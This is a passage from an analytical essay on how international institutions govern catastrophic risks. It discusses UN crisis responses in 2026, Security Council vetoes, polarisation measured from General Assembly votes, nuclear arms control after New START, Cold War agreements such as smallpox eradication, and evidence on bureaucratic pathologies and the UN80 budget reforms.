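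The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was the kind of shock that Guterres had in mind, and it gives some idea of what was lost by not having the platform. About a month after the war began, he set up a task force, which required no new powers. According to UN News' *Middle East war* (2026), it brought together the Office for Project Services, the UN's trade and shipping bodies and the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses. The group designed a system for registering and monitoring ships that carried fertiliser, and spent four months consulting governments. Moreira da Silva reported overwhelming support and wrote that the system was ready to start, "subject to the will of all Parties".

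A standing procedure might have saved a few weeks, which mattered because the strait closed during the planting season. But by the summer the UN had a plan and an organisation to carry it out, and was still waiting for governments in the region to consent. The emergency platform wouldn't have given it the power to act without their consent.

### When overlap helps

Many critics of the UN want to tidy up its fragmented mandates, but Kreienkamp and Pegram warn against too much tidying. They argue that overlap and duplication make a complex system more resilient, because other parts can take over when one fails and several bodies can try different approaches.

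Suppose an organisation has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous outbreak in time. If three such organisations watch independently, the chance that at least one notices is 99.2%. Independence is essential, since three organisations that all rely on reports from the same government will miss whatever that government hides. Kreienkamp and Pegram mention the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans online sources in many languages for signs of disease. A system like this adds more protection than a second office that reads the same official reports.

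The same number of organisations can also make things worse when all of them have to act, rather than any one being able to do the job. If three of them must each approve a response, and each does so in time with probability 0.8, the chance that the response goes ahead is only 51%. This helps reconcile Kreienkamp and Pegram's praise of overlap with their claim that governments have made the multilateral system less resilient by adding to it.

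Kreienkamp and Pegram acknowledge that overlap has another drawback. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that complexity favours those with the most resources, because they can press their case in many places, often informally. A large country can send lawyers and scientists to every meeting about AI or geoengineering, while a small one may have a single diplomat to cover them all.

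The argument for redundancy also doesn't justify leaving gaps. Several bodies look for new diseases, and merging them would be a mistake, but nobody has the job of feeding the world after a nuclear winter. Filling that gap wouldn't require a single authority over everything. The WHO, the FAO and the World Organisation for Animal Health already run a joint early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people, and Rhodes and Kemp judge that governments cover the borders between these fields reasonably well.

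### Fisher and Sandberg's five conditions

Fisher and Sandberg would go further than joint projects. They object that most reformers begin with a favourite system of government and then apply it to the world. They prefer to begin with how connected networks behave, and derive five conditions that any institution must meet to govern catastrophic risks:

- It accepts that certainty and control are usually out of reach.
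- It can make decisions quickly and change them.
- It monitors the network and acts on what it learns.
- Its members cooperate and coordinate.
- It invests in resilience before a disaster.

Monitoring can give early warning of some tipping points, because some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach one. Other systems change without warning. Measurements can also mislead once they become targets, because people start working to improve the number instead of the thing it measures.

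Fisher and Sandberg conclude that most, if not all, current institutions do not meet these conditions. They call strengthening the existing system "ill-conceived in principle and dangerous in practice". The policy scholar Adriana Abdenur, by contrast, has argued that it is the most effective and legitimate way to deal with poorly understood risks.

They support this verdict mainly with theory. They check 14 proposed approaches against their list and find that three satisfy it completely, but all three are methods of planning or management, which still need an organisation with the authority to use them. They don't test whether institutions that met the conditions did better than those that didn't.

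Fisher and Sandberg could have used smallpox as a case. The WHO's campaign at first relied on vaccinating whole populations. In the late 1960s a team in Nigeria ran short of vaccine, so it searched for new cases and vaccinated the people around each patient. This worked so well that the campaign adopted it elsewhere. The teams monitored a network, acted quickly on what they found, and brought R below 1. The campaign therefore supports several of Fisher and Sandberg's conditions, but it was a specialised agency from the 1940s that met them. Smallpox was an unusually favourable target, with visible symptoms and no animal host, so the same agency might not do as well against another disease. Even so, it is hard to see why strengthening such a body would be dangerous in principle.

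Cooperation is the condition an institution can do least to meet by itself. Fisher and Sandberg cite a rule, named after the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, that the least enthusiastic party sets the limit on joint action. To monitor dangerous pathogens or AI systems across the whole network, for example, inspectors would need the governments that control laboratories and data centres to let them in.

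## Polarisation: decisions that need the consent of rivals

Polarisation is a growing distance between the positions of states, or of parties within them, which narrows what all can accept. It can lead a government to turn inspectors away even when it has nothing to hide, because it distrusts whoever proposed the inspection or because voters have just elected a leader who campaigned against international bodies. Between states, polarisation leads to vetoes and failed attempts at consensus. Within a state, it makes promises less reliable, because the legislature may refuse to ratify a treaty or the next government may withdraw from it.

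### Measuring distance from votes

Researchers usually measure the political distance between states from their votes in the UN General Assembly. The simplest measure is the share of resolutions on which two countries vote the same way, but it changes whenever the agenda does. Suppose two governments vote the same way on six of ten resolutions one year. The next year, the Assembly drops two texts they both supported and adds two about a war that divides them. Their agreement falls from 60% to 40%, though neither has changed its position.

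*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) presents a method that corrects for this. The method gives each country a position on a line, called its ideal point. Each resolution has a point on the line where countries tend to switch from voting yes to abstaining, and another where they tend to switch from abstaining to voting no. A computer searches for the positions and switching points that best fit all the votes, allowing for some randomness. A resolution that nearly everyone supports has little effect on the result, because countries with different positions mostly vote the same way on it.

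To compare one year with another, the model uses resolutions that come back with almost the same wording. It keeps the switching points of these resolutions fixed, so a country that stops supporting one is counted as having moved. The resulting line reflects each country's position towards the international order led by the United States.

Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* estimates that in 2025 the United States was much further from almost every other country than before. Israel and Argentina followed it most closely, and Hungary and Paraguay moved towards it, but most countries stayed roughly where they were. So the recent increase in distance comes largely from one very powerful country changing its position, and less from the world splitting into two camps.

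Votes on Ukraine have changed more widely. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) reports that 141 states backed a resolution supporting Ukraine just after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but only 79 backed one in December 2025. The United States first voted against such a resolution in February 2025, alongside Russia, according to The Diplomat's *How Did Asian Countries Vote in the 2025 UN Resolution* (2025). The resolutions differed in content, which may explain some of the fall in support. Elcano Royal Institute's *Power politics and the fear factor* suggests that some governments also gave up positions they believed in because dissent had become risky. If so, their votes reflect American pressure as well as their own views.

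Assembly votes have other limits as evidence. Most resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for disarmament without giving up any weapons. Some governments vote with their regional bloc or trade votes for favours. The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, and the estimates leave out that agreement. Some votes also have little to do with existential risk. For example, the United States' vote in March 2025 against creating an International Day of Hope is weak evidence of whether it would help to deflect an asteroid.

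A single dimension may also be too simple to describe how states vote, and *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) examines whether a second is needed. The Security Council holds too few contested votes for the same approach to work well, so *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches* (Bailey, Lee and Voeten) uses governments' speeches there instead.

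### The Security Council since 2022

Permanent members vetoed 18 draft resolutions between January 2022 and September 2025, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, which leaves out vetoes of amendments. They have vetoed at least three more in 2026.

| Year | Drafts vetoed | By Russia alone | By Russia and China | By the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
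| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026, to November | At least 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the 2026 vetoes were about Iran. On 7 April Russia and China blocked a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran's ambassador had called an attempt "to punish the victim" (UN News' *Security Council* (2026)). On 17 September they blocked an American proposal to let UN experts spend another year monitoring the sanctions that Britain, France and Germany had brought back in 2025 over Iran's nuclear programme. Eleven members voted for the proposal (Lederer's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)).

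The third concerned Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975. A US draft would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and replaced the UN's peacekeeping mission. It won 11 votes on 30 October, but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft that would simply have renewed the mission won three votes (Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026)), so the mission's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years (Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026)).

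Counts of vetoes vary slightly with the definition. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) describes an American veto in March, but the *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) doesn't include it. The draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed anyway.

Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 30 vetoed drafts from 1990 to 2014 and 37 from 2015 to 2024, a rise from 1.2 a year to 3.7. The voting rule and the five permanent members stayed the same throughout, so the Council's design can't explain the increase. That design does allow a disagreement among the five to stop the other ten members from acting, as the great powers intended in 1945.

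Most vetoes have little to do with existential risk. Of the 58 drafts that permanent members vetoed between 2000 and September 2025, 37 were about Syria or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Sievers and Daws, 2025, *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*). But Russia also vetoed a draft on climate change and security in 2021, and one on weapons of mass destruction in outer space in 2024. Another Russian veto in 2024 ended the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the vetoed draft of September 2026 would have extended a similar panel for Iran. Without these panels, governments that already disagree about how to respond to a nuclear programme lose a shared source of facts about it.

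Veto counts are also an imperfect measure of deadlock. Governments often drop a draft when they expect a veto, which makes the count too low. At other times they force a vote they know they will lose, to make a rival block the text in public.

Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a Security Council veto to debate it, unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. It had held 21 such meetings by the time it debated the Hormuz veto (United Nations (2026)). In October 2026, the Assembly's president acknowledged that the debates "cannot substitute" for Council action (UN News, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). Permanent members have continued to use the veto, though the debates may embarrass them.

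Members can also obstruct the Council without voting. A dispute over the Iran sanctions kept it from agreeing on who would lead its committees in 2026, and by August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

The choice of the next UN Secretary-General also depends on the consent of rival permanent members of the Security Council. CIVICUS's *UN* (2026) describes candidates who say little about human rights for fear of offending a permanent member. In a straw poll on 30 November, only one permanent member voted against Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates (Banjo, 2026, *Only 1 Permanent Member Voted Against UAE's Candidate in Latest Security Council*), but one such vote is enough to block a candidate in the formal vote.

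### Promises that may not outlast an election

Polarisation within a country often goes beyond disagreement over policy. Goncharenko, Sokolshchik and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Shaping Consolidation*, define it as a state of society in which two opposed political groups view each other negatively and with distrust. International commitments can then become associated with one side, which gives the other a reason to undo them. The United States is the most important example because it founded or funded so many postwar multilateral institutions.

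| Body or agreement | First departure | Return | Second departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | November 2020 | February 2021 | January 2026 |
| WHO | Gave notice in July 2020 | Cancelled the notice in January 2021 | January 2026 |
| UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | December 2018 | July 2023 | Due at the end of December 2026 |

President Trump began or ordered every departure in the table, and President Biden made every return. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of US memberships, which led him to direct the government on 7 January 2026 to leave 66 more organisations and treaties, 31 of them connected to the UN. They include the 1992 climate convention, under which governments negotiated Kyoto and Paris, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump, announced in February 2025 that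 it would leave the WHO too.

A government can also weaken an institution without leaving it. The United States still owed the UN about $4.2 billion in October 2026, according to *Crisis and Opportunity at the UN* (Firmin, 2026). It has kept its seats on the Security Council and at the IMF and the World Bank, where it can block major decisions.

This kind of alternation affects other countries' decisions even while the United States is a member. If each presidential election has an even chance of bringing in someone who would leave an agreement, the chance that American membership survives five elections is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Moving a whole economy off fossil fuels is likely to take longer than five election cycles, so partners in a climate agreement have good reason to hold back.

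Ratification is meant to make commitments last longer. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so in practice some opposition senators have to agree. Presidents who don't expect to get those votes can make an agreement on their own authority, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but the next president can cancel it the same way.

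Senate votes on nuclear arms control give a rough idea of how the obstacle has grown.

| Treaty | Year of vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 1988 | 93 | 5 |
| START I | 1992 | 93 | 6 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48 | 51 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | 95 | 0 |
| New START | 2010 | 71 | 26 |

The Moscow Treaty was the exception in 2003 because it had no inspections of its own and required little that either government wasn't already planning. Senators have become much less willing to support treaties that impose real constraints.

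Party politics doesn't explain every case. George W. Bush, a Republican, took the United States back into UNESCO in 2003 after an absence of almost twenty years. In 1997, a few months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments. The United States stayed out of Kyoto largely because its two parties agreed on that condition.

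### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Trump rejected an extension that day and called for a new and better treaty.

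The two governments had voted together on Ukraine less than a year before, so similar votes in the General Assembly evidently don't mean that two countries can agree on weapons.

Trump also wants China to join the talks. China has refused, arguing that it has roughly 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each. A third power makes the bargaining harder even if all three are willing. Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but each of three powers may want at least as many warheads as the other two combined, in case they act together. If their arsenals are *A*, *B* and *C*, this requires *A* ≥ *B* + *C* and *B* ≥ *A* + *C*, and adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*C*. The same reasoning applies to each power, so all three would be satisfied only if none had any warheads. Real governments may accept less than this, but American planners do worry about facing Russia and China together.

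The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has many more members, about 190 states. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years or so. The latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Members last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026)).

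Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) describes the text that failed at the 2026 review conference as modest, mainly reaffirming what members had agreed at earlier conferences. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the latest draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The article adds that different disputes sank the two previous conferences. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States rejected a proposed conference on the Middle East.

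Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks members came remarkably close to a deal in 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to agree to both the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament. Both could be right, since the text committed the nuclear powers to so little that they had few reasons to fear it.

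The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Members have never used one to adopt a final document, probably because a nuclear power would be unlikely to change its behaviour in response to a text it had voted against. The treaty remains in force even without a final document. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members still speak strongly in favour of the treaty but have done little to carry out their commitments.

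### Agreements between enemies

Rivals can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and in 1967 they presented identical texts to the other negotiators while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Soviet leaders particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and they became willing to sign once the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. The treaty probably helped keep that number down, along with American and Soviet protection of allies that might otherwise have built their own.

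Smallpox eradication also began in the Cold War. The Soviet Union stopped taking part in the WHO in 1949 and returned in the mid-1950s. At the 1958 World Health Assembly in Minneapolis, the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed eradicating the disease everywhere. The Assembly agreed the following year, but the campaign had little money. In 1966 members approved a larger budget by only two votes, and the doubts were more about cost and feasibility than about East-West rivalry.

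Donald Henderson, an American, ran the expanded programme from Geneva. Smallpox was killing around two million people a year when the programme started in 1967. The Soviet Union eventually donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, while American experts and money supported the work in West Africa and elsewhere. The whole effort cost about $300 million, and the countries that had the disease paid most of it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, when Somalia was at war with Ethiopia.

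Proposed explanations for why these efforts succeeded include fewer powers, a shared fear and easy verification. The table compares the efforts with two less successful cases.

| Case | Whose consent it needed | Shared fear | Could others check compliance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three nuclear powers | Fallout, and war after the Cuban missile crisis | Yes, from a distance | Agreed and largely kept |
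| NPT, 1968 | Two superpowers, then many other states | More nuclear-armed states | Largely, through inspections | Agreed, with a few violations |
| Smallpox eradication, 1967–1980 | Every country with the disease | The disease itself | Yes, by looking for cases and scars | Succeeded |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Two superpowers, then many other states | Moderate | No | Agreed, but the Soviet Union cheated |
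| Successor to New START | Two powers, or three with China | Apparently weaker than in the 1960s | Yes, with satellites and inspectors | None when the treaty expired |

The number of powers matters less than one might expect. Eradicating smallpox required the cooperation of dozens of governments, some of them at war. The NPT worked reasonably well even though China and France refused to join until 1992. A treaty can start with whichever states are willing, whereas the Security Council can act only if all five permanent members agree or abstain.

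The 1963 test ban is the clearest evidence that verification helps rivals agree. The negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. In less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, the two sides and Britain then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect without inspections, and left underground tests legal. The same rivals negotiated over both kinds of test, so the difference in verification probably decided which kind they banned.

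Governments sometimes sign treaties they can't verify, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows, and being able to verify a treaty doesn't ensure that they will sign it. Satellites and inspectors could verify a successor to New START far better than anyone could verify the test ban in 1963, but the United States and Russia do not both seem to want one strongly enough. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis only nine months before the Moscow talks on the test ban. Shared fear is harder to measure than the number of powers involved, though, and it is easy to infer the fear from the agreement it is meant to explain.

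Few governments would have to consent to a limit on training advanced AI, but they would find it hard to verify. A satellite can spot a large data centre but can't show what kind of model its owner is training there. A limit on engineered pathogens would need the consent of more governments, because many countries have suitable laboratories, and would be even harder to verify, because a weapons programme can look like vaccine research.

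### Disagreement as a sign of representation

Earlier decades were more harmonious partly because many developing countries were still colonies and had not yet joined the UN. The United States cast no vetoes before 1970 because it could usually count on a majority, but the membership changed as colonies became independent. *Rules of Order* (Patrick, 2023) describes how decolonisation gave developing countries a platform to resist and reshape international rules, including those for the world economy.

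Southern Africa was one of the subjects that African governments pressed at the UN. According to Security Council Report, the United States, Britain and France together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. In the same years, African governments could make the Council vote on apartheid, and in 1977 it imposed a binding arms embargo on South Africa. The veto record makes the period look deadlocked, but the UN could have avoided these disputes only by ignoring the subject.

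Wider representation may also make agreements last longer, because governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to write. Patrick is nevertheless uneasy about many developing countries' reluctance to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He understands their reasons, but thinks their silence undermines the idea that UN members protect one another from attack. Many of those governments would answer that Western states showed less concern about wars elsewhere.

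Disagreement is much harder to defend when a permanent member uses its veto. When Russia and China blocked the panel on Iran in September 2026, they overruled governments including those of Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Panama.

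## Bureaucracy: faults of secretariats and limits set by governments

Even when rivals agree on something, a secretariat usually has to carry it out. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly until September 2026, warned in her closing speech that the UN would not last without deep reform. According to People's Daily's *80th session of UN General Assembly concludes* (2026), she wanted to free it from "overlapping structures and mandates, as well as a heavy bureaucratic mentality".

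The common complaint about bureaucracy in multilateral institutions usually combines four charges. Secretariats act slowly, follow procedures that no longer serve a purpose, duplicate one another's work, and protect their own jobs and budgets. Only the last charge is clearly about the staff's motives. Governments could cause the other three faults by demanding more approvals, reports and offices.

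### Five ways a bureaucracy can defeat its purpose

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore trace many failures to bureaucracy. Written rules and expert staff give a secretariat its authority, as in Weber's model. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the same features can lead the staff to undermine the organisation's stated mission. They call this a pathology and describe five ways it can happen.

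Secretariats can come to treat a procedure as the goal. UN officials who help to rebuild a country after a war want it to have a stable government, and they treat an election as a sign of success, so they have held elections that many of them thought premature. In Bosnia, voters confirmed the ethnic division that outside powers had intervened to prevent. But the staff were not solely responsible for the timing, because the 1995 peace agreement required elections within nine months.

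Rules meant to work everywhere can fail where local conditions differ. When several Asian currencies collapsed in 1997, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America. The Asian governments hadn't been overspending, and the IMF later admitted its advice had made matters worse.

Small exceptions to a rule can add up until nobody remembers why the rule existed, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Barnett and Finnemore see something similar at the UN refugee agency, which before 1980 insisted that refugees return home only if it was safe and they wanted to go. The agency gradually began to weigh that principle against other aims, such as peacebuilding, and more refugees went back against their will. Barnett and Finnemore knew of no study that had looked for this process in an international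 organisation, so the example is tentative.

Staff who share the same training and get little feedback can stop noticing evidence that doesn't fit their view. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared the World Bank's account of Lesotho with what historians and geographers knew about the country. The Bank described a nation of farmers whom the modern economy had barely reached, although many of Lesotho's men worked in South African mines. It described exactly the problems it knew how to solve, and its projects there had a poor record.

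Finally, departments with different values can work against each other. During the Bosnian war, UN relief staff wanted above all to help civilians, while other staff thought the UN's authority depended on staying neutral. The Security Council had authorised force to protect the "safe areas" where civilians had taken refuge, but UN officials were reluctant to use it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops captured one of these areas, Srebrenica, and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

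### Governments as the source of the trouble

Srebrenica also supports a different explanation, that governments limited what the UN could do. In 1993 the UN Secretary-General advised that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops. The Security Council chose an option with about 7,600.

In economists' terms, governments are the principal, which delegates a task, and the secretariat is the agent, which carries it out. Principal-agent theory usually explains how agents get away with pursuing their own ends, since principals can't watch everything they do. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall argues instead that governments are more likely than staff to betray an organisation's original purpose. When governments found an organisation, they expect to gain from its common goal. Later their circumstances change, each finds reasons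 to bend the organisation to its own interests, and no court can stop them.

Governments can limit secretariats in several ways. They can write a mandate vague enough for rivals to sign, or give the staff conflicting tasks, such as protecting one side's civilians while staying neutral. They can earmark money for favourite projects, or pay late. They also control the top jobs. By custom, an American has always run the World Bank and a European the IMF. If the work goes badly, governments can blame the staff, who depend on them for next year's budget.

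Barnett and Finnemore object that principal-agent analysis works only if researchers can say in advance what the staff want. Otherwise, researchers can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by inventing a motive for it. The same objection applies to explanations based on bureaucratic culture, which is also easy to blame in hindsight. The table lists observations that could help tell the two accounts apart.

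| What to look at | Suggests the staff are at fault | Suggests governments are at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from governments | More independent bodies do worse | More independent bodies do better |
| Warnings before a failure | Staff missed or ignored the problem | Staff asked for money or authority and members refused |
| Where a mistake recurs | Wherever staff use the same procedure | Where a powerful member has something to gain |
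| After members pay in full and agree on a clear task | The fault remains | The fault fades |

The IMF's advice in Asia seems to have been largely a staff failure, because it is hard to see which powerful member gained from deeper recessions. In Bosnia, both governments and UN staff were at fault. The Security Council refused the troops, but UN commanders also turned down requests for air strikes that they had the authority to approve.

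### Does independence go with better results?

Lall tested the claim in the table's first row on 53 organisations. He measured their performance with ratings that the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments published between 2008 and 2013. Most of these ratings covered how far each organisation achieved its aims, how well it controlled costs, and how well it responded to the people and groups it dealt with.

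To measure independence, Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations and checked their accounts. An organisation could score up to one point on each of six items:

- whether its staff propose new policies
- whether they draft the budget
- whether they prepare the agenda for the governing body
- whether members decide by majority, by a larger majority or unanimously
- the share of contributions that comes from sources other than governments
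- the share of income that the organisation earns for itself.

He then scored the same six items using only the organisation's formal rules. The two scores often differed, with a correlation of just 0.35.

Lall's regressions used the average of the five governments' ratings, scaled from 0 to 1, and controlled for an organisation's age, number of staff, and whether it had offices outside its home country. Each extra point of independence in practice was associated with a rating about 0.11 higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.17). An extra point of formal independence was associated with a rating only 0.02 higher, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The model with independence in practice accounts for 22% of the variation in the ratings, and the one with formal independence for 3%.

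This is evidence against the view that governments should control secretariats more tightly, but it doesn't prove that independence improves results. Governments may leave an organisation alone because it is already doing well, and private donors may prefer to give to successful ones. Lall tried to rule out these explanations by using the technical difficulty of an organisation's work, which should make interference harder without directly affecting results. But one of his measures of technical difficulty is the share of senior managers with a graduate qualification in the field, and well-qualified managers may do better work. Lall advises caution about this test.

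More than three-quarters of the organisations in the sample work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health, and governments may accept an independent food agency more readily than an independent weapons inspectorate. The ratings also measure ordinary performance, and an organisation can do well in most years but still fail in a rare emergency that its routines don't fit. Barnett and Finnemore claim only that bureaucracies are prone to such failures, so good average results don't refute them.

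Lall also compared two food agencies in Rome with similar memberships, governing bodies and numbers of staff. Among 50 organisations that Britain or Australia had rated, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) the fifth-lowest. Both are quite independent on paper, but in practice committees of government delegates write the FAO's main policies, and its governing bodies nearly always decide by consensus, even where the rules call for a vote. Western food exporters blocked its plan for a world food reserve in the 1940s, and from 1980 rich countries cut, delayed or withheld their contributions when they disliked what developing countries were asking for. The World Food Programme's staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies during the Cold War despite opposition from the United States, its largest donor.

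The comparison supports Lall's argument, but it also fits Barnett and Finnemore's point about feedback. The World Food Programme delivers food, so its donors can see fairly quickly whether it is doing its job. The FAO mostly collects data and gives advice, and the effects of that work are harder to trace. The World Food Programme also complicates the complaint about earmarking, because it depends on voluntary contributions and donors attach conditions to most of them.

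Lall extended the work in a 2023 book, which covers 54 organisations and adds a sixth set of ratings. According to the University of Oxford's summary, he again concludes that governments' narrow interests threaten performance more than runaway bureaucracies do. The two samples overlap heavily, so the book isn't an independent check on the article.

### UN80 and the mandates

Guterres began a reform called UN80 in March 2025, the UN's eightieth anniversary year. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on states to carry forward UN80 Initiative* (2026), it has three parts: making the Secretariat more efficient, reviewing mandates, and reorganising agencies and programmes.

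The review of mandates counted more than 40,000 resolutions and decisions that governments had adopted since 1946. More than 85% of the mandates still in force had no provision for reviewing or ending them, so old tasks tend to remain while new ones accumulate. Governments write the mandates that the staff carry out. The General Assembly adopted another 317 resolutions in the session that Baerbock closed with her warning about overlapping mandates.

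In March 2026, the Assembly promised to change its habits. Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026) sets out the main commitments. Governments that propose a new mandate should first circulate a short note on its purpose, its likely cost and existing mandates. New texts should include a review date and, where suitable, an end date. Governments should request meetings and reports only when they need them. A working group will continue until April 2027.

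The Assembly's committees faced the first real test that autumn. The Center, part of New York University, notes that such promises are harder to keep in a drafting room where "every delegation wants its paragraph back". Its researchers also find that most of the tools for cutting back mandates already existed, but governments hadn't used them regularly.

### The cash shortage

UN80 is also a response to a lack of money. The Assembly set the regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and abolished some 2,900 posts. The financial controller Jose Navarro argues in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) that these cuts don't address the main problem, which is that members pay late or not at all. In autumn 2025 the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve fund to pay its staff, then $357 million more from other accounts. The United States paid $827 million in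 September 2026, about a sixth of what it owed.

A 75-year-old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even if it had never received that money. Suppose the Assembly approves a budget of $100 million every year and members pay 80% of each bill. In the first year, the UN receives and spends $80 million. It has to count the missing $20 million as unspent and deduct it from the next year's bills. In the second year, it bills $80 million and receives $64 million, and in the third it receives $51 million. Cutting waste wouldn't stop this decline, though late payments would slow it.

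In June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN would otherwise have had to give back $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, welcomed the change but said the real solution was for everyone to pay in full. The staff couldn't have changed the rule, so on this point the evidence supports the account that blames governments.

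American officials could reply that financial pressure works. The United States told the General Assembly in September that it had cut the UN's budget by 15% and eliminated more than 4,000 posts, according to allAfrica (2026). Those figures are higher than the UN's own, but the Assembly did approve large cuts, and it might not have done so if the UN had had plenty of money. Navarro answers that a government with objections can say what it is withholding and why, then negotiate. Unexplained debts force managers to freeze hiring and postpone work regardless of which programmes are wasteful.

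### Cuts and mergers

In October 2026, Guterres asked for a further 1.2% cut, which would bring the 2027 budget to $3.3 billion. He also wants to move more posts to cheaper cities, especially Nairobi, and downgrade 14 senior positions (allAfrica, 2026). By then the Secretariat had cut 3,116 posts, partly by inviting staff to leave early. Inviting people to leave is kinder than dismissing them, but it gives managers less control over which skills they lose.

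Mergers have been harder to agree on. Guterres wanted to close UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS, by the end of 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*). Its board, on which only governments can vote, unanimously decided on 26 October to keep it but make it smaller (allAfrica, 2026, *Kenya*). The staff couldn't have saved UNAIDS without those governments, although its director welcomed the decision, as one would expect from a self-protecting bureaucracy. A plan to merge UN Women with the UN's population fund was also still in dispute in September (Cullinan, 2026, *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*).

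The savings from mergers can be modest. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) puts the savings from combining two training bodies at up to $7 million, or about 0.2% of the UN's regular budget.

### Efficiency and spare capacity

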